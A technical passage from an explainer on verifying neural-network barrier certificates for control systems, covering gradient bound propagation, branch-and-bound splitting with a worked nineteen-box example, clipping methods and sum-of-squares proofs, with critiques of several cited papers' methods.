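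Their example is a mass moving along a line, with position p, velocity v and a force u between −1 and 1, so that dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u. In the sign convention used here, the barrier function is

h = 0.05 − ReLU(√2·p + v) − ReLU(√2·p − v),

and the box has p between −0.1 and 0 and v between −0.1 and 0.1. Both neurons are uncertain. The constant bounds place ∂h/∂p between −√2 and 0, and ∂h/∂v between −1 and 1. The lower limit on ∂h/∂p relies on the fact that the two neurons are never active together, because their inputs add up to 2√2·p, which is never positive in this box. Bounding each slope separately would give −2√2.

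The term (∂h/∂p)·v is now at least −√2·max(0, v), a ReLU expression in v that a standard verifier can handle. In general, the method of Hu and colleagues produces a piecewise linear bound on the whole condition and passes it to an existing verifier. They report a verified rate 20% higher than that of baselines using interval arithmetic, in less total time.

The shortcut depends on the ReLU's constant slopes, so it does not work for smooth activations. It also works less well at the kinks, because if a kink passes through a box, the bound on that neuron's slope stays at 0 to 1 no matter how small the box becomes. The condition must then hold for the gradients on both sides of the kink and every gradient in between. With tanh, the range of slopes narrows as the box shrinks.

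### Linear bounds on smooth gradients

Vertovec and colleagues first released a method for smooth activations in November 2025. It bounds the gradient by linear functions of the state, which preserves the connection between the gradient and the dynamics when the two are multiplied.

They begin with a linear relaxation of each activation's slope, using two parallel lines. For tanh on the interval from −1 to 2, this gives

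−0.116z + 0.304 ≤ 1 − tanh²(z) ≤ −0.116z + 1.003.

They then multiply out the chain rule from the last layer to the first. At each layer, they apply the McCormick inequalities to the product of the slopes collected so far and the next layer's slopes. In their experiments, they always average the two McCormick bounds. The procedure gives linear lower and upper bounds for each entry of ∇h.

The dynamics need linear bounds as well. For these the method uses a first-order Taylor expansion around a point c in the region,

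f(x) = f(c) + ∇f(c)·(x − c) + remainder,

and computes a certified range for the remainder from the second derivatives of f. For the pendulum's gravity term sin θ, this works well on small regions. If θ runs from 0.2 to 0.3 and c is the midpoint, the remainder is at most 0.0004. Over the full 60 degrees on either side of the vertical, the same formula allows a remainder of 0.47, more than half the largest value of sin θ.

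Another round of McCormick inequalities combines the bounds on ∇h and f into a linear bound on ∇h·f, and adding the bound on αh gives a linear bound on ∇h·f + αh. The method divides the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, instead of boxes. A linear function on a triangle takes its minimum at a corner, so the minimum of the bound is still easy to compute.

Systems with a free input also need a lower bound on the largest value of v_j·u_j, where v_j measures how strongly input j raises h. If the input limits have opposite signs, a valid lower bound is the larger of two products: the lower bound on v_j times the upper input limit, and the upper bound on v_j times the lower input limit. The November 2025 version of the paper prints the lower bound on v_j in both products, which is not valid in general. For example, if the input limits are −1 and 1 and v_j is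 known only to lie between −1 and 1, the printed formula gives 1, but the true maximum is 0 at any state where v_j = 0. This step affects only the two benchmarks with free inputs, whose results are reliable only if the code uses the correct formula.

### How much faster than an exact solver?

For comparison, Vertovec and colleagues gave the same trained networks to dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers. All the networks used tanh, and α was 1 throughout. They ran the tests on a modest computer with an older Intel processor and a 6 GB graphics card.

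| Benchmark | System | Hidden layers | Regions | Vertovec and colleagues | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 states, exponential and sine terms | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 2 states, cubic term, two obstacles | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 | aircraft avoiding an obstacle, 3 states | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timeout |
| Darboux | 2 states, polynomial | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
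| 2D-Control | 2 states, 2 free inputs | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | not applicable |
| Cart-Pole | 4 states, 1 free input | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

Bound propagation was more than 300 times faster than dReal on both problems that dReal finished, and it covered the entire state space in all six problems. Part of the speedup comes from the graphics card, since solvers like dReal make little use of parallel hardware. This advantage is useful in practice, but it means the ratio does not compare the algorithms alone.

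A larger network makes each bound slower to compute, and extra state variables increase the number of regions to bound. Every network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons took between 0.7 and 1.7 milliseconds per region, whether the system had two states or four, while the much larger Darboux network took 16 milliseconds. The cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, needed about 2,100 times as many regions as Barrier 2, although their networks had hidden layers of the same size.

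The formula makes a separate check on the outer faces unnecessary only if unsafe states cover the entire boundary of the state space, which they do in none of the six benchmarks. For the cart-pole, they cover the limits on the cart's position but not those on the pole's angle or either velocity. A successful check therefore shows only that a system starting in C can avoid the unsafe states for as long as it stays in the region under study.

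Vertovec and colleagues published the work in June 2026. They did not compare it with verifiers for ReLU networks, because their networks use tanh. The table gives no times for auto_LiRPA's gradient nodes, so it is unclear how much the specialized treatment of the gradient improves on the general one.

### Exact ranges for activation slopes

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed LightCROWN, a simpler approach that replaces the linear bounds on each slope with the slope's exact range. For tanh, the slope peaks at 1 when z = 0 and falls as z moves away in either direction. Its minimum over an interval is therefore at the end farther from zero. Its maximum is 1 if the interval contains zero, and otherwise is the slope at the nearer end.

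For inputs between −1 and 2, the slope of tanh is 0.420 at −1 and 0.071 at 2. The interval contains zero, where the slope reaches its maximum of 1, so the exact range is from 0.071 to 1. For other smooth activations, such as the sigmoid, the method evaluates the slope at both ends of the interval and at any of the slope's turning points in between, then takes the smallest and largest values.

LightCROWN then uses interval arithmetic to bound the gradient, working backward through the network. It starts with the last layer's weights and multiplies by the range of slopes and the weights of each earlier layer in turn. The signs of the factors determine which limits give the lower and upper bounds. For example, a weight of −2 times a slope between 0.071 and 1 gives a contribution between −2 and −0.142. Finally, LightCROWN multiplies the gradient bounds by bounds on the dynamics, again using interval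 arithmetic.

Those bounds on the dynamics also come from a Taylor expansion around the midpoint of the box. The formula for the remainder uses the full diagonal of the box as the distance from the midpoint, although no state in the box is farther away than half the diagonal. Since the remainder grows with the square of the distance, the resulting bound on it is sound but four times larger than necessary.

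### When is an exact range better than a line?

Exact ranges are not always better than linear bounds, because a range omits how the slope depends on z. But they can prove conditions that linear bounds cannot. Suppose a proof requires 1.1 minus the slope to be positive for z between −1 and 2. The exact range gives a minimum of 0.1, which proves it. The upper line used by Vertovec and colleagues reaches 1.12 at z = −1, so it gives −0.02 and fails to prove the condition.

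Suppose the expression is 1.1 − 0.1z minus the slope. Interval arithmetic combines the largest slope, 1, with the largest z, 2, and gets −0.1. But the slope is 1 only at z = 0 and is tiny at z = 2. The line reflects this drop and gives a minimum of 0.08, close to the true value of just under 0.1. Both kinds of bound are sound, so a verifier could compute both and keep the tighter one.

### What LightCROWN gained

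Zhang and colleagues tested LightCROWN on a pendulum, a simple car model with three states and a planar quadrotor with six. Each barrier function was a tanh network with one hidden layer, which had 6 neurons for the pendulum, 64 for the car and 8 for the quadrotor. They compared LightCROWN with a CROWN baseline, which they made by removing the ReLU-specific steps from Hu and colleagues' code.

Each network was trained in two ways, with regular training and with adversarial training, which adds worst-case disturbances to the training states. The table gives the percentage of grid cells along the boundary of C for which each method proved the condition.

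| System | Training | Baseline, α = 0 | LightCROWN, α = 0 | Baseline, α = 0.5 | LightCROWN, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | regular | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| Pendulum | adversarial | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Car | regular | 83.4 | 86.0 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| Car | adversarial | 75.6 | 90.5 | 67.2 | 80.4 |
| Quadrotor | regular | 48.8 | 71.2 | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| Quadrotor | adversarial | 37.5 | 92.8 | 13.6 | 44.7 |

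The largest gain is for the quadrotor with adversarial training at α = 0, where LightCROWN verified 92.8% of the cells in 903 seconds and the baseline verified 37.5% in 1,503 seconds. The branch-and-bound method of Wang and colleagues reached 42.1% on the same problem. The quadrotor's grid has only six cells along each dimension, so the cells are wide and the neurons' inputs vary widely within each one. Loose slope bounds probably matter most there. The pendulum's grid has 600 cells per dimension, and all the methods performed almost equally well on it.

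The rates fall as α grows because boundary cells include some states outside C, where a larger α makes the condition stricter. No rate in the table reaches 100%, so none of these barrier functions has a complete proof.

With regular training and α above zero, LightCROWN did no better than the baseline on any system. The largest shortfall was for the car at α = 0.1, where LightCROWN verified 47.9% of the cells and the baseline verified 50.5%. These differences are small, but they contradict the paper's claim that exact slope ranges always lead to tighter bounds on the gradient. If every bound were at least as tight, LightCROWN would verify every cell that the baseline does.

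Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the bounds are distributed. After regular training, LightCROWN's bounds cluster just on the passing side of zero, so a small αh term makes many of them fail. The baseline's bounds are more spread out, and some pass by a larger margin. This explanation implies that the baseline's bounds are tighter in some cells. The likely cause is the same as in the second tanh example, where replacing the slope with a range loses its dependence on the state.

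LightCROWN outperformed the two alternatives on larger networks. For the car, with a network of 128 hidden neurons and α = 0.5, it verified 78% of the cells, against 53% for each alternative. In the tests of network size, it was sometimes slightly faster than the alternatives and sometimes slightly slower.

The baseline limits what can be concluded from these numbers, because it is a modified research code and not the current verifier of Li and colleagues, whose library already has its own rule for the slope of tanh. Zhang and colleagues describe the method of Vertovec and colleagues as an alternative with more parameters to choose, but they did not run it. All the networks they tested had a single hidden layer, so the gradient contained no products of slopes from different layers. In deeper networks, interval arithmetic would have to multiply the ranges of these slopes repeatedly, which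 leaves linear bounds more room to improve the result.

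## Splitting and pruning subdomains

A single bound over the whole region, even a tight one, almost never decides a barrier condition. The region contains states inside C, where the derivative condition must hold, and states far outside, where it usually fails and doesn't matter. The verifier separates them by branch and bound. It computes bounds for a box, removes the box if the bounds settle the query there, and otherwise splits it into smaller boxes and repeats.

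### The loop

Write F(x) for the derivative expression ∇h(x)·(dx/dt) + αh(x). The query is that F(x) ≥ 0 or h(x) < 0 at every state x of a box D. Adapted to this query, the procedure that Li and colleagues describe looks like this:

```
search D by gradient descent for a state with h >= 0 and F < 0
if the search finds one: return "falsified"

boxes = [D]
while boxes is not empty:
    if the time limit has passed: return "unknown"
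    batch = take up to N boxes from the list
    for every box in batch, in parallel on the GPU:
        compute low_F <= F(x) and high_h >= h(x) over the box
        if low_F >= 0:     remove the box     # condition certified
        else if high_h < 0: remove the box    # box lies outside C
        else:
            search the box for a counterexample
            if the search finds one: return "falsified"
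            cut the box in two and put both halves on the list
return "verified"
```

The first pass through the loop bounds all of D at once, and easy queries end there.

A counterexample must violate both alternatives, so the search tries to make the larger of F(x) and −h(x) negative. The search comes before the proof because one counterexample is enough to end verification, whereas a proof must cover every state. Li and colleagues repeat the search on the smaller boxes, where counterexamples can be easier to find.

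The removed boxes and the boxes on the list always cover D together. When the list is empty, every state of D therefore lies in a removed box, where a certified bound settles the query. This holds for any order of work and any choice of cuts, so a poor splitting rule can add days to the running time but can't cause a false "verified" result.

The verifier can remove a box for either of two reasons. If low_F ≥ 0, then at every state in the box, h falls no faster than the derivative condition allows. If high_h < 0, the box lies entirely outside C. This second bound proves nothing about how the system moves inside the box, where a crash may be certain from many states, but the verifier can ignore those states because a system that starts in C never reaches them.

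Checking the sign of h also takes less computation, because it involves neither the gradient nor the dynamics. Vertovec and colleagues bound h first and compute the rest only where they still need it. This saves more work as the number of state variables grows. If C is a ball that touches every side of its box, it fills 79% of the box with two state variables but only 8% with six.

### A worked example with nineteen boxes

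Take a system with one state variable, dx/dt = x + π(x). Without control, x would grow exponentially. The controller pushes back with −2x, clipped to the range from −1.5 to 1.5, which a network with two ReLU neurons computes exactly:

π(x) = ReLU(1.5 − 2x) − ReLU(−2x − 1.5) − 1.5.

Let h(x) = 1 − x², so that C is the interval from −1 to 1, and let α = 1 and D = [−2, 2]. Between 0 and 0.75 the controller is not clipped, dx/dt = −x, and F(x) = 1 + x². Above 0.75 it pushes with its full 1.5, so dx/dt = x − 1.5 and

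F(x) = −2x(x − 1.5) + 1 − x² = 1 + 3x − 3x².

F is at least 1 throughout C, so C is forward invariant. At x = 1.5, however, the full push exactly balances the growth, so dx/dt = 0. Since h = −1.25 there, F is also −1.25. Checking the derivative condition on the whole box therefore fails, even though the certificate is valid.

F and h have the same values at x and −x, so we only need to consider the right half of D. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the verifier finds the range of dx/dt with linear bounds on the ReLU neurons, multiplies it by the range of the gradient −2x using interval arithmetic, and adds the lowest value of h. It always splits a subdomain at its midpoint.

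| Box | Lower bound on F | Upper bound on h | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | −5 | 1 | cut |
| [0, 1] | 0 | 1 | condition certified |
| [1, 2] | −5 | 0 | cut |
| [1, 1.5] | −1.25 | 0 | cut |
| [1.5, 2] | −5 | −1.25 | outside C |
| [1, 1.25] | −0.0625 | 0 | cut |
| [1.25, 1.5] | −1.25 | −0.5625 | outside C |
| [1, 1.125] | 0.484 | 0 | condition certified |
| [1.125, 1.25] | 0 | −0.266 | outside C |

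On [0, 1], the input of the first neuron ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. Its upper line gives π(x) ≤ −1.5x, so dx/dt ≤ −0.5x ≤ 0. The gradient −2x is also at most 0, so its product with dx/dt is at least 0. Since h is also at least 0 here, F ≥ 0.

On the box [1, 1.25], the gradient lies between −2.5 and −2, and dx/dt lies between −0.5 and −0.25, so their product is at least 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The lowest value of h is 1 − 1.25² = −0.5625. Adding the two gives a lower bound on F of −0.0625, so the verifier has to split the box. The true minimum of F there is +0.0625. The interval bound is lower because it combines the gradient at x = 1 with the velocity at x = 1.25.

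After the cut, the left piece passes, because 2 × 0.375 − 0.2656 = 0.484. On the right piece, h is at most 1 − 1.125² = −0.266, so the piece lies outside C. (The condition also holds there, with a bound of exactly 0.)

The right half takes nine boxes, five of which are final pieces. The left half takes another nine, and D itself is one more, for a total of 19. Since h = −3 at both ends of D, C does not reach the edge of D, which completes the invariance proof.

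The verifier cannot use the sign of h to prune a box that contains x = 1, because h is zero there. It also cannot use the derivative condition if the box extends beyond x = 1.264, because F is negative from there on. The box that starts at 1 must therefore end before 1.264, and the first midpoint that allows this is 1.25, so the small boxes gather just to the right of x = 1.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of boxes. On [1, 1.25], the McCormick inequalities and a chord below h give F ≥ 4.75 − 3.75x, whose minimum is 0.0625, so the box passes without another cut. The whole proof then takes 15 boxes. Proving the strict inequality F > 0 takes more boxes, because the bound of exactly 0 on [0, 1] no longer suffices. One more cut gives bounds of 0.75 and 0.5 on the two halves, for a total of 23 boxes with the simple arithmetic.

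The gradient search finds no counterexample here. From x = 1.5, where −h is 1.25, it moves left until it reaches x = 1.175. There F and −h are both 0.38, and a step either way raises one of them. From x = 0.2 it moves to x = 0, where F = 1. The search cannot prove that 0.38 is the lowest value anywhere, so the boxes are necessary.

### Where to cut

With several state variables, the verifier must also choose which side of a box to cut. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side, but which side is longest depends on the units. If the engineer gives the pendulum's angle in degrees instead of radians, that side becomes 57 times as long, and the verifier will cut the angle repeatedly before cutting the velocity.

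Li and colleagues usually prefer a rule based on the linear lower bound a·x + b, which the verifier has already computed. The rule splits the box along the variable with the largest product of |aᵢ| and the box's width in that variable. This product is how much that variable alone can lower the bound, and it does not depend on units. For the small pendulum box in the previous section, the bound was 0.5θ + 0.1ω − 0.04 and both sides were 0.1 long. The products are 0.05 for θ and 0.01 for ω, so the rule splits along θ.

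Li and colleagues acknowledge that this rule doesn't always help. It can even run forever. For example, the expression x·x + 0.1y + 0.5, with x and y between −1 and 1, is never below 0.4. A verifier that averages the two McCormick lower bounds on x·x gets −1 with no slope in x, so its overall bound is 0.1y − 0.5. The rule then cuts y every time, but no number of cuts in y can raise the bound above −0.4. Two rounds of cuts in x would settle the query. A dedicated bound for squares avoids this problem, and cutting the longest side every few rounds avoids all problems of this kind because every side then shrinks.

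Zhang and colleagues halve a box along every dimension at once. For their quadrotor, which has six state variables, one such split produces 2⁶ = 64 pieces. Halving along one dimension at a time also produces 64 pieces after six rounds, but only if no box can be pruned along the way.

Vertovec and colleagues use simplices, which are triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and cut each one across its longest edge. They argue that boxes suit barrier conditions poorly because these conditions couple several state variables, which makes the best direction for a cut hard to identify. The edges of a simplex can run diagonally, so the cuts need not follow the coordinate axes. With six state variables, a simplex also has only seven corners, while a box has 64. However, it takes many simplices to fill a box. The standard construction uses n! for n variables, which is 2 for two variables,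 24 for four and 720 for six.

Verifiers can split neurons instead of states. They treat an uncertain ReLU neuron as active in one subproblem and inactive in the other, so it needs no relaxation in either. With U uncertain neurons there can be 2^U subproblems, regardless of the number of state variables. Neuron splitting therefore suits image classifiers, which have thousands of inputs. Control problems, by contrast, have few state variables and large boxes, and a barrier condition still contains products after every ReLU is fixed. In the worked example, fixing both neurons would make π linear on each piece, but F would still be quadratic and change sign at 1.264.

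### Clipping away the part already proved

A linear bound that fails to prove the query on a whole box often proves it on part of the box. Ordinary branch and bound keeps only the minimum of the bound, but *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) keeps the linear function and uses it to shrink the boxes.

On the box [1, 2] from the example, linear bounds give F ≥ 7 − 6x, which is positive up to x = 1.167. The tangent to h at the midpoint gives h ≤ 3.25 − 3x, which is negative beyond x = 1.083. Neither bound covers the whole box alone, but together they cover every state in it, so nothing remains to check. The loop above used seven boxes on this interval, or five with McCormick bounds.

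With several state variables, the undecided part is a piece of the box on one side of a flat surface, k·x + d ≤ 0. *Clip-and-Verify* has two ways to use it. Relaxed clipping replaces the box by the smallest box that contains the undecided part. To find the new upper limit on xᵢ when kᵢ is positive, it sets every other variable to the end of its range that leaves xᵢ the most room, and solves for xᵢ:

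new upper limit = (−d − Σ over j ≠ i of min(kⱼ·lowⱼ, kⱼ·highⱼ)) / kᵢ,

unless the old limit is already lower. If kᵢ is negative, the same formula gives a new lower limit. If a lower limit ends up above an upper one, the undecided part is empty and the verifier removes the box.

In an example by Zhou and colleagues, x₁ runs from −1 to 2 and x₂ from −2 to 1, and the constraint is x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. Setting x₂ to its maximum of 1 gives x₁ ≤ 1, and setting x₁ to its minimum of −1 gives x₂ ≥ 5/7. These bounds shrink the box to about one sixteenth of its original area. Half of the smaller box still violates the constraint, because the constraint's boundary is slanted and the box's sides are parallel to the axes.

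Complete clipping does follow the line. For each neuron it chooses, it computes the lowest and highest values of the neuron's linear bound over only those states of the box that satisfy the constraint. With one constraint, this means minimizing a·x + c over a box subject to k·x + d ≤ 0. A standard device, the Lagrange multiplier, turns the problem into a search over one number β ≥ 0:

maximize over β:  [min over the box of (a + βk)·x] + c + βd.

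The bracket is easy to compute because it is the minimum of a linear function over a box. The whole expression is concave and piecewise linear in β, and its slope changes only where some entry of a + βk changes sign. The algorithm sorts these breakpoints and finds the one where the expression is largest. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. It can stop at any point because any non-negative multipliers give a sound bound.

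In the two-variable example, the network is ReLU(x₁ − 7x₂ + 6) − ReLU(5x₁ − x₂ − 7), and the verifier must prove that its output is not negative. The constraint describes the half of the problem in which the first neuron is inactive. The initial lower bound is −3.17. Relaxed clipping shows that the second neuron is also inactive, which raises the bound to −2. The first neuron's input can still reach 2 in the clipped box, so the verifier has to relax that neuron, and the lower line of the relaxation goes down to −2. Complete clipping lowers this input's upper limit to its true value, 0. Both neurons then output 0, which completes the proof for this half.

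When the verifier splits a box of states rather than neurons, it applies relaxed clipping after the split. It clips each half separately, using the linear bound inherited from the parent box. Each half is smaller than its parent, so the other variables have less room to vary and the new limits are tighter.

The control results in *Clip-and-Verify* are for Lyapunov functions, which certify stability rather than safety. But their queries have nearly the same form as barrier queries, because the condition has to hold only inside a curved set within a larger box. On a benchmark of 40 such queries for learned controllers, the verifier verified all 40 with or without clipping, but complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems it processed from 142 million to 5.3 million.

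The time fell much less than the number of subproblems. Relaxed clipping after the cut needed 66 million subproblems and 98 seconds, while complete clipping needed 5.3 million and 84 seconds, because each subproblem takes far longer with complete clipping. On nn4sys, a benchmark from outside control, complete clipping reduced the count only slightly further than relaxed clipping and took more than twice as long.

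The gain from clipping is clearest on the hardest tasks. For a planar quadrotor, the verifier without clipping did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours after 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours after 1.1 billion. For a larger set of starting states, only complete clipping finished, taking 29 hours. Li and colleagues include clipping in their verifier. Whether it helps as much with barrier functions still needs to be tested, since they usually involve different networks and margins.

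### How many boxes does a proof need?

Suppose F ≥ m throughout a region, so that m is the margin, and suppose the certified bound on a piece of width r is at most L·r below the true minimum. A piece is certain to pass once L·r ≤ m, which means at width m/L. If the region is w wide in each of n state variables, a uniform grid of such pieces has

(wL/m)ⁿ pieces.

The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which is the familiar obstacle to using grids in high dimensions. A smaller margin m also requires more pieces. With six variables, halving m multiplies the number of pieces by 64.

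Better bounds change the formula itself. If the error is at most K·r², a width of √(m/K) is enough, and the grid has (w√(K/m))ⁿ pieces. Halving the margin with six variables then multiplies the count by only 8. For w = 4, m = 0.1 and L = K = 10:

| State variables | Pieces, error 10r | Pieces, error 10r² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160,000 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10⁶ |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁹ |

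On a cell of size r, interval arithmetic generally has an error proportional to r, while McCormick bounds, first-order Taylor expansions and linear bounds on smooth activations have errors proportional to r². If a ReLU neuron's kink passes through the cell, the error is again proportional to r. LightCROWN computes exact slope ranges but multiplies them with interval arithmetic, which suggests that their advantage should fade as cells shrink. Consistent with this, its largest gains came on the coarsest grid.

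Adaptive splitting needs fewer pieces than a uniform grid. In the worked example, the proof ends with 10 pieces, while a uniform grid as fine as the smallest piece, which is 0.125 wide, would have 32. If each split cuts a box in two, a proof that starts from one box and ends with k pieces requires 2k − 1 bounds, so bounding the boxes that are later split only about doubles the work. The region counts of Vertovec and colleagues also include regions that they later split. In their experiments, the mesh stayed coarse over most of the state space and became fine only where the derivative expression or h was close to zero.

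The "or" in the barrier query also increases the amount of splitting needed. The margin at a state is the larger of F and −h, and its smallest value in the worked example is 0.38, at x = 1.175. Near such a state the verifier switches from one alternative to the other, but a single alternative has to hold across each whole piece. The margin must therefore cover the change in F or h across the piece as well as the looseness of the bounds, and that change is proportional to r however tight the bounds are. This affects only the pieces along the surface where the switch happens, and covering a surface in n dimensions takes about (w/r)ⁿ⁻¹ pieces rather than (w/r)ⁿ.

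### Zero margin

The loop must end if the margin is positive, the bound errors shrink to zero as the box's width does, and the splitting rule eventually shrinks every side of the box. If the margin is zero, the loop may run forever, even when the certificate is valid.

If the worked example instead uses the barrier function h(x) = 2.25 − x², the certified set C extends from −1.5 to 1.5. No valid certificate for this system can cover a larger set, because beyond 1.5 the full push is too weak to stop x from growing without limit. The new h meets the derivative condition everywhere in C, its gradient is not zero at the boundary, and C is forward invariant.

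The verifier still cannot finish, because F and h are both zero at x = 1.5 and both negative just beyond it. Midpoint cuts leave the box [1.5, 2], then [1.5, 1.75], then [1.5, 1.625], and so on. Each box contains x = 1.5, so the upper bound on h is never negative. Each also contains states where F is negative, so the lower bound on F is never high enough.

A slightly smaller set avoids the problem but leaves out some recoverable states. With h = 1.96 − x², C reaches 1.4 and the margin is 0.095, while with h = 2.2201 − x², C reaches 1.49 and the margin falls to 0.010. Here the boundary of C consists of two points, so each halving of the margin requires only a few more boxes. In a system with six state variables, the boundary is a five-dimensional surface, and the verifier would have to refine every part of it where the margin is small. If an engineer wants to certify nearly every recoverable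 state, the last few per cent will probably take most of the computing time.

Stability certificates always have zero margin at the target state, because their main inequality becomes an equality there. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance or exclude a small neighbourhood of the target. A similar remedy for a barrier function is to certify a slightly smaller C.

### Pruning by the signs at the corners

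The loop is sound only if a certified bound justifies every removal. The boundary search of Zhang and colleagues relaxes this rule by discarding any cell where h has the same sign at all the corners.

For example, the test wrongly discards the cell [−2, 2] when h(x) = 1 − x², because h = −3 at both ends. This cell contains all of C, including both boundary points, so no cells remain to be checked. The algorithm as printed would then return "SAFE" whatever the dynamics, even if dx/dt = 1, which carries the system out of C.

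A finer grid makes such a miss less likely but does not rule it out. A neural network can have a narrow bump or dent between grid points, and cells are often wide when there are many state variables, because the number of cells grows quickly with dimension. The quadrotor grid has only six cells per dimension but 46,656 in total. The paper's pseudocode also keeps a cell only if two corner values have strictly opposite signs. With cells 0.5 wide, the boundary point x = 1 is a grid point, so h is exactly zero there and the test discards the cells on both sides. An exact zero is improbable in a trained network, but a verifier shouldn't rely on that.

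A certified bound on h over the whole cell removes both problems. The method would discard a cell only if the upper bound on h is negative or the lower bound is positive. On [−2, 2], the maximum of h is 1, so any sound upper bound is at least 1 and the cell stays. With loose bounds, the method may keep some cells that the boundary doesn't touch, which takes extra time, but it cannot discard a cell that the boundary crosses. The certified test is not necessarily slower, because with six state variables it replaces 64 evaluations of the network with one pass of bound propagation.

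### Undecided boxes and verified rates

Some boxes may remain undecided when the time or the allowed number of cuts runs out. Li and colleagues' verifier then returns "unknown", whereas Zhang and colleagues' algorithm returns "UNSAFE". Their paper says that the safety condition "is violated" in the remaining region.

A negative lower bound only means that the minimum might be negative, so a box that still has one when splitting stops does not show that the certificate is unsafe. If the worked example had stopped at boxes of width 0.25, the box [1, 1.25] would have remained with a bound of −0.0625, and the algorithm would have labelled the certificate unsafe even though F is never below 0.0625 in that box.

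A single point where the system can leave C breaks forward invariance, so a high verified rate is not a partial safety guarantee. LightCROWN's rate of 92.8% on the quadrotor leaves 7.2% of the boundary cells unproved, and these may or may not contain such a point.

The rate measures the fraction of cells certified, not how often the system visits them, so it is also not the probability that the system is safe. A controller may steer most trajectories toward the undecided cells. The rate depends on the grid as well. For example, if a method certifies 8 of 10 cells, the rate is 80%. Cutting each certified cell into four raises it to 32 of 34, or 94%, without proving anything new.

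Verified rates are still useful for comparing bounding methods on the same network and grid, which is how Zhang and colleagues mainly use them. The rates also show what share of the cells remains undecided. Zhang and colleagues suggest passing these cells to an exact solver, which would be too slow for the whole boundary but might be fast enough for a small remainder. The result would be a proof if the solver proved the condition on all of those cells and certified bounds on h had replaced the corner test.

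## How the form of the barrier function affects verification

Bound propagation treats every barrier function h as a graph of elementary operations, but other methods rely on h having a particular form. If h is a polynomial, the derivative condition can be proved algebraically. If h is a ReLU network, a program can check its linear pieces one at a time. For some large systems, an h that never increases in any state variable needs checking only at the corners of a few boxes. The form of h also limits the shape of C, and therefore how much of S a certificate can cover.

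### Polynomials and sums of squares

A sum of squares is never negative. For the hand-made pendulum certificate, dh/dt = θ² + θω + ω², and

θ² + θω + ω² = (θ + ω/2)² + (3/4)ω².

This identity proves that dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state, without any boxes or bounds, and anyone can check it by multiplying out.

Most derivative conditions hold only inside C, so their proofs need an extra term. Take dx/dt = x³ − 2x, h(x) = 1 − x² and α = 1. The derivative expression is F(x) = 1 + 3x² − 2x⁴, which is negative beyond x = 1.33 and so cannot be a sum of squares. However,

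F(x) = (1 + x²) + 2x²·h(x).

Inside C, h is non-negative, so both terms are too. The identity doesn't prove the condition outside C, but no proof is needed there. The multiplier 2x² limits the condition to C, as the alternative "h(x) < 0" does in a verification query.

Sum-of-squares programming finds such identities by computer. It lists the monomials up to some degree d in a vector m(x) and writes a polynomial of degree 2d as m(x)ᵀQm(x), where Q is a symmetric matrix. If Q has no negative eigenvalues, the polynomial is a sum of squares. For the pendulum, m(x) contains θ and ω, and Q has 1 on the diagonal and 1/2 elsewhere, with eigenvalues 1/2 and 3/2. The search for Q is a semidefinite program, which is convex, so any local optimum is also global. If h is unknown too, the problem is no longer convex, because h is multiplied by an unknown multiplier. A common remedy is to fix one of the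 two while improving the other, then switch.

The number of rows of Q equals the number of monomials, which is (n + d)!/(n! d!) for n state variables:

| Degree of the condition | 2 states | 6 states | 12 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 28 | 91 |
| 6 | 10 | 84 | 455 |
| 8 | 15 | 210 | 1,820 |

With twelve states and degree 8, Q has about 1.7 million independent entries. For a fixed degree, the number of entries grows much more slowly with the number of states than the size of a grid does, but complicated safe sets need high degrees. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work. It proposes a restricted version of the method in which each square contains at most two monomials. The restriction makes the optimization easier but excludes some sums of squares.

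If the search for a sum-of-squares certificate fails, the condition may still be true. Motzkin's polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, for example, is never negative but is not a sum of squares. A semidefinite solver also works with floating-point numbers, so the identity it returns holds only approximately, and a rigorous proof needs enough margin to absorb the rounding error.

If h is quadratic and C is bounded, C is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. The pendulum's ellipse covered only about a fifth of the recoverable states. Polynomials of higher degree allow C to have dents and several separate parts, but Vertovec and colleagues note that the user usually has to choose the monomials carefully.

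The dynamics must be polynomial too, which rules out the pendulum's sin θ in its original form. Lifting gets around this by adding variables. With s = sin θ and c = cos θ, the pendulum obeys

ds/dt = cω,  dc/dt = −sω,  dω/dt = s + u,  s² + c² = 1,

and all of these equations are polynomial. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) applies this idea to robots. Each added variable enlarges Q.

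### A neural controller inside a polynomial proof

A neural controller makes the closed loop non-polynomial, even if h and the machine's own dynamics are polynomials. One solution is to describe each neuron by polynomial constraints. The output v of a ReLU neuron with input z is the only number that satisfies

v ≥ 0,  v ≥ z,  v(v − z) = 0.

This description is exact, but it adds one variable per neuron. For a system with two states and a controller with 64 neurons, the number of monomials up to degree 2 rises from 6 to 2,278.

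Another solution is to replace the network with a polynomial and treat the difference as a disturbance. In the nineteen-box example of the previous section, the controller pushes back with −2x, clipped to the range from −1.5 to 1.5. On C, which is the interval from −1 to 1, it differs from −1.75x by at most 0.25. So π(x) = −1.75x + e with |e| ≤ 1/4, and the derivative expression becomes

F = 1 + x²/2 − 2xe = 3/4 + x²/4 + (x/2 − 2e)² + 4(1/16 − e²).

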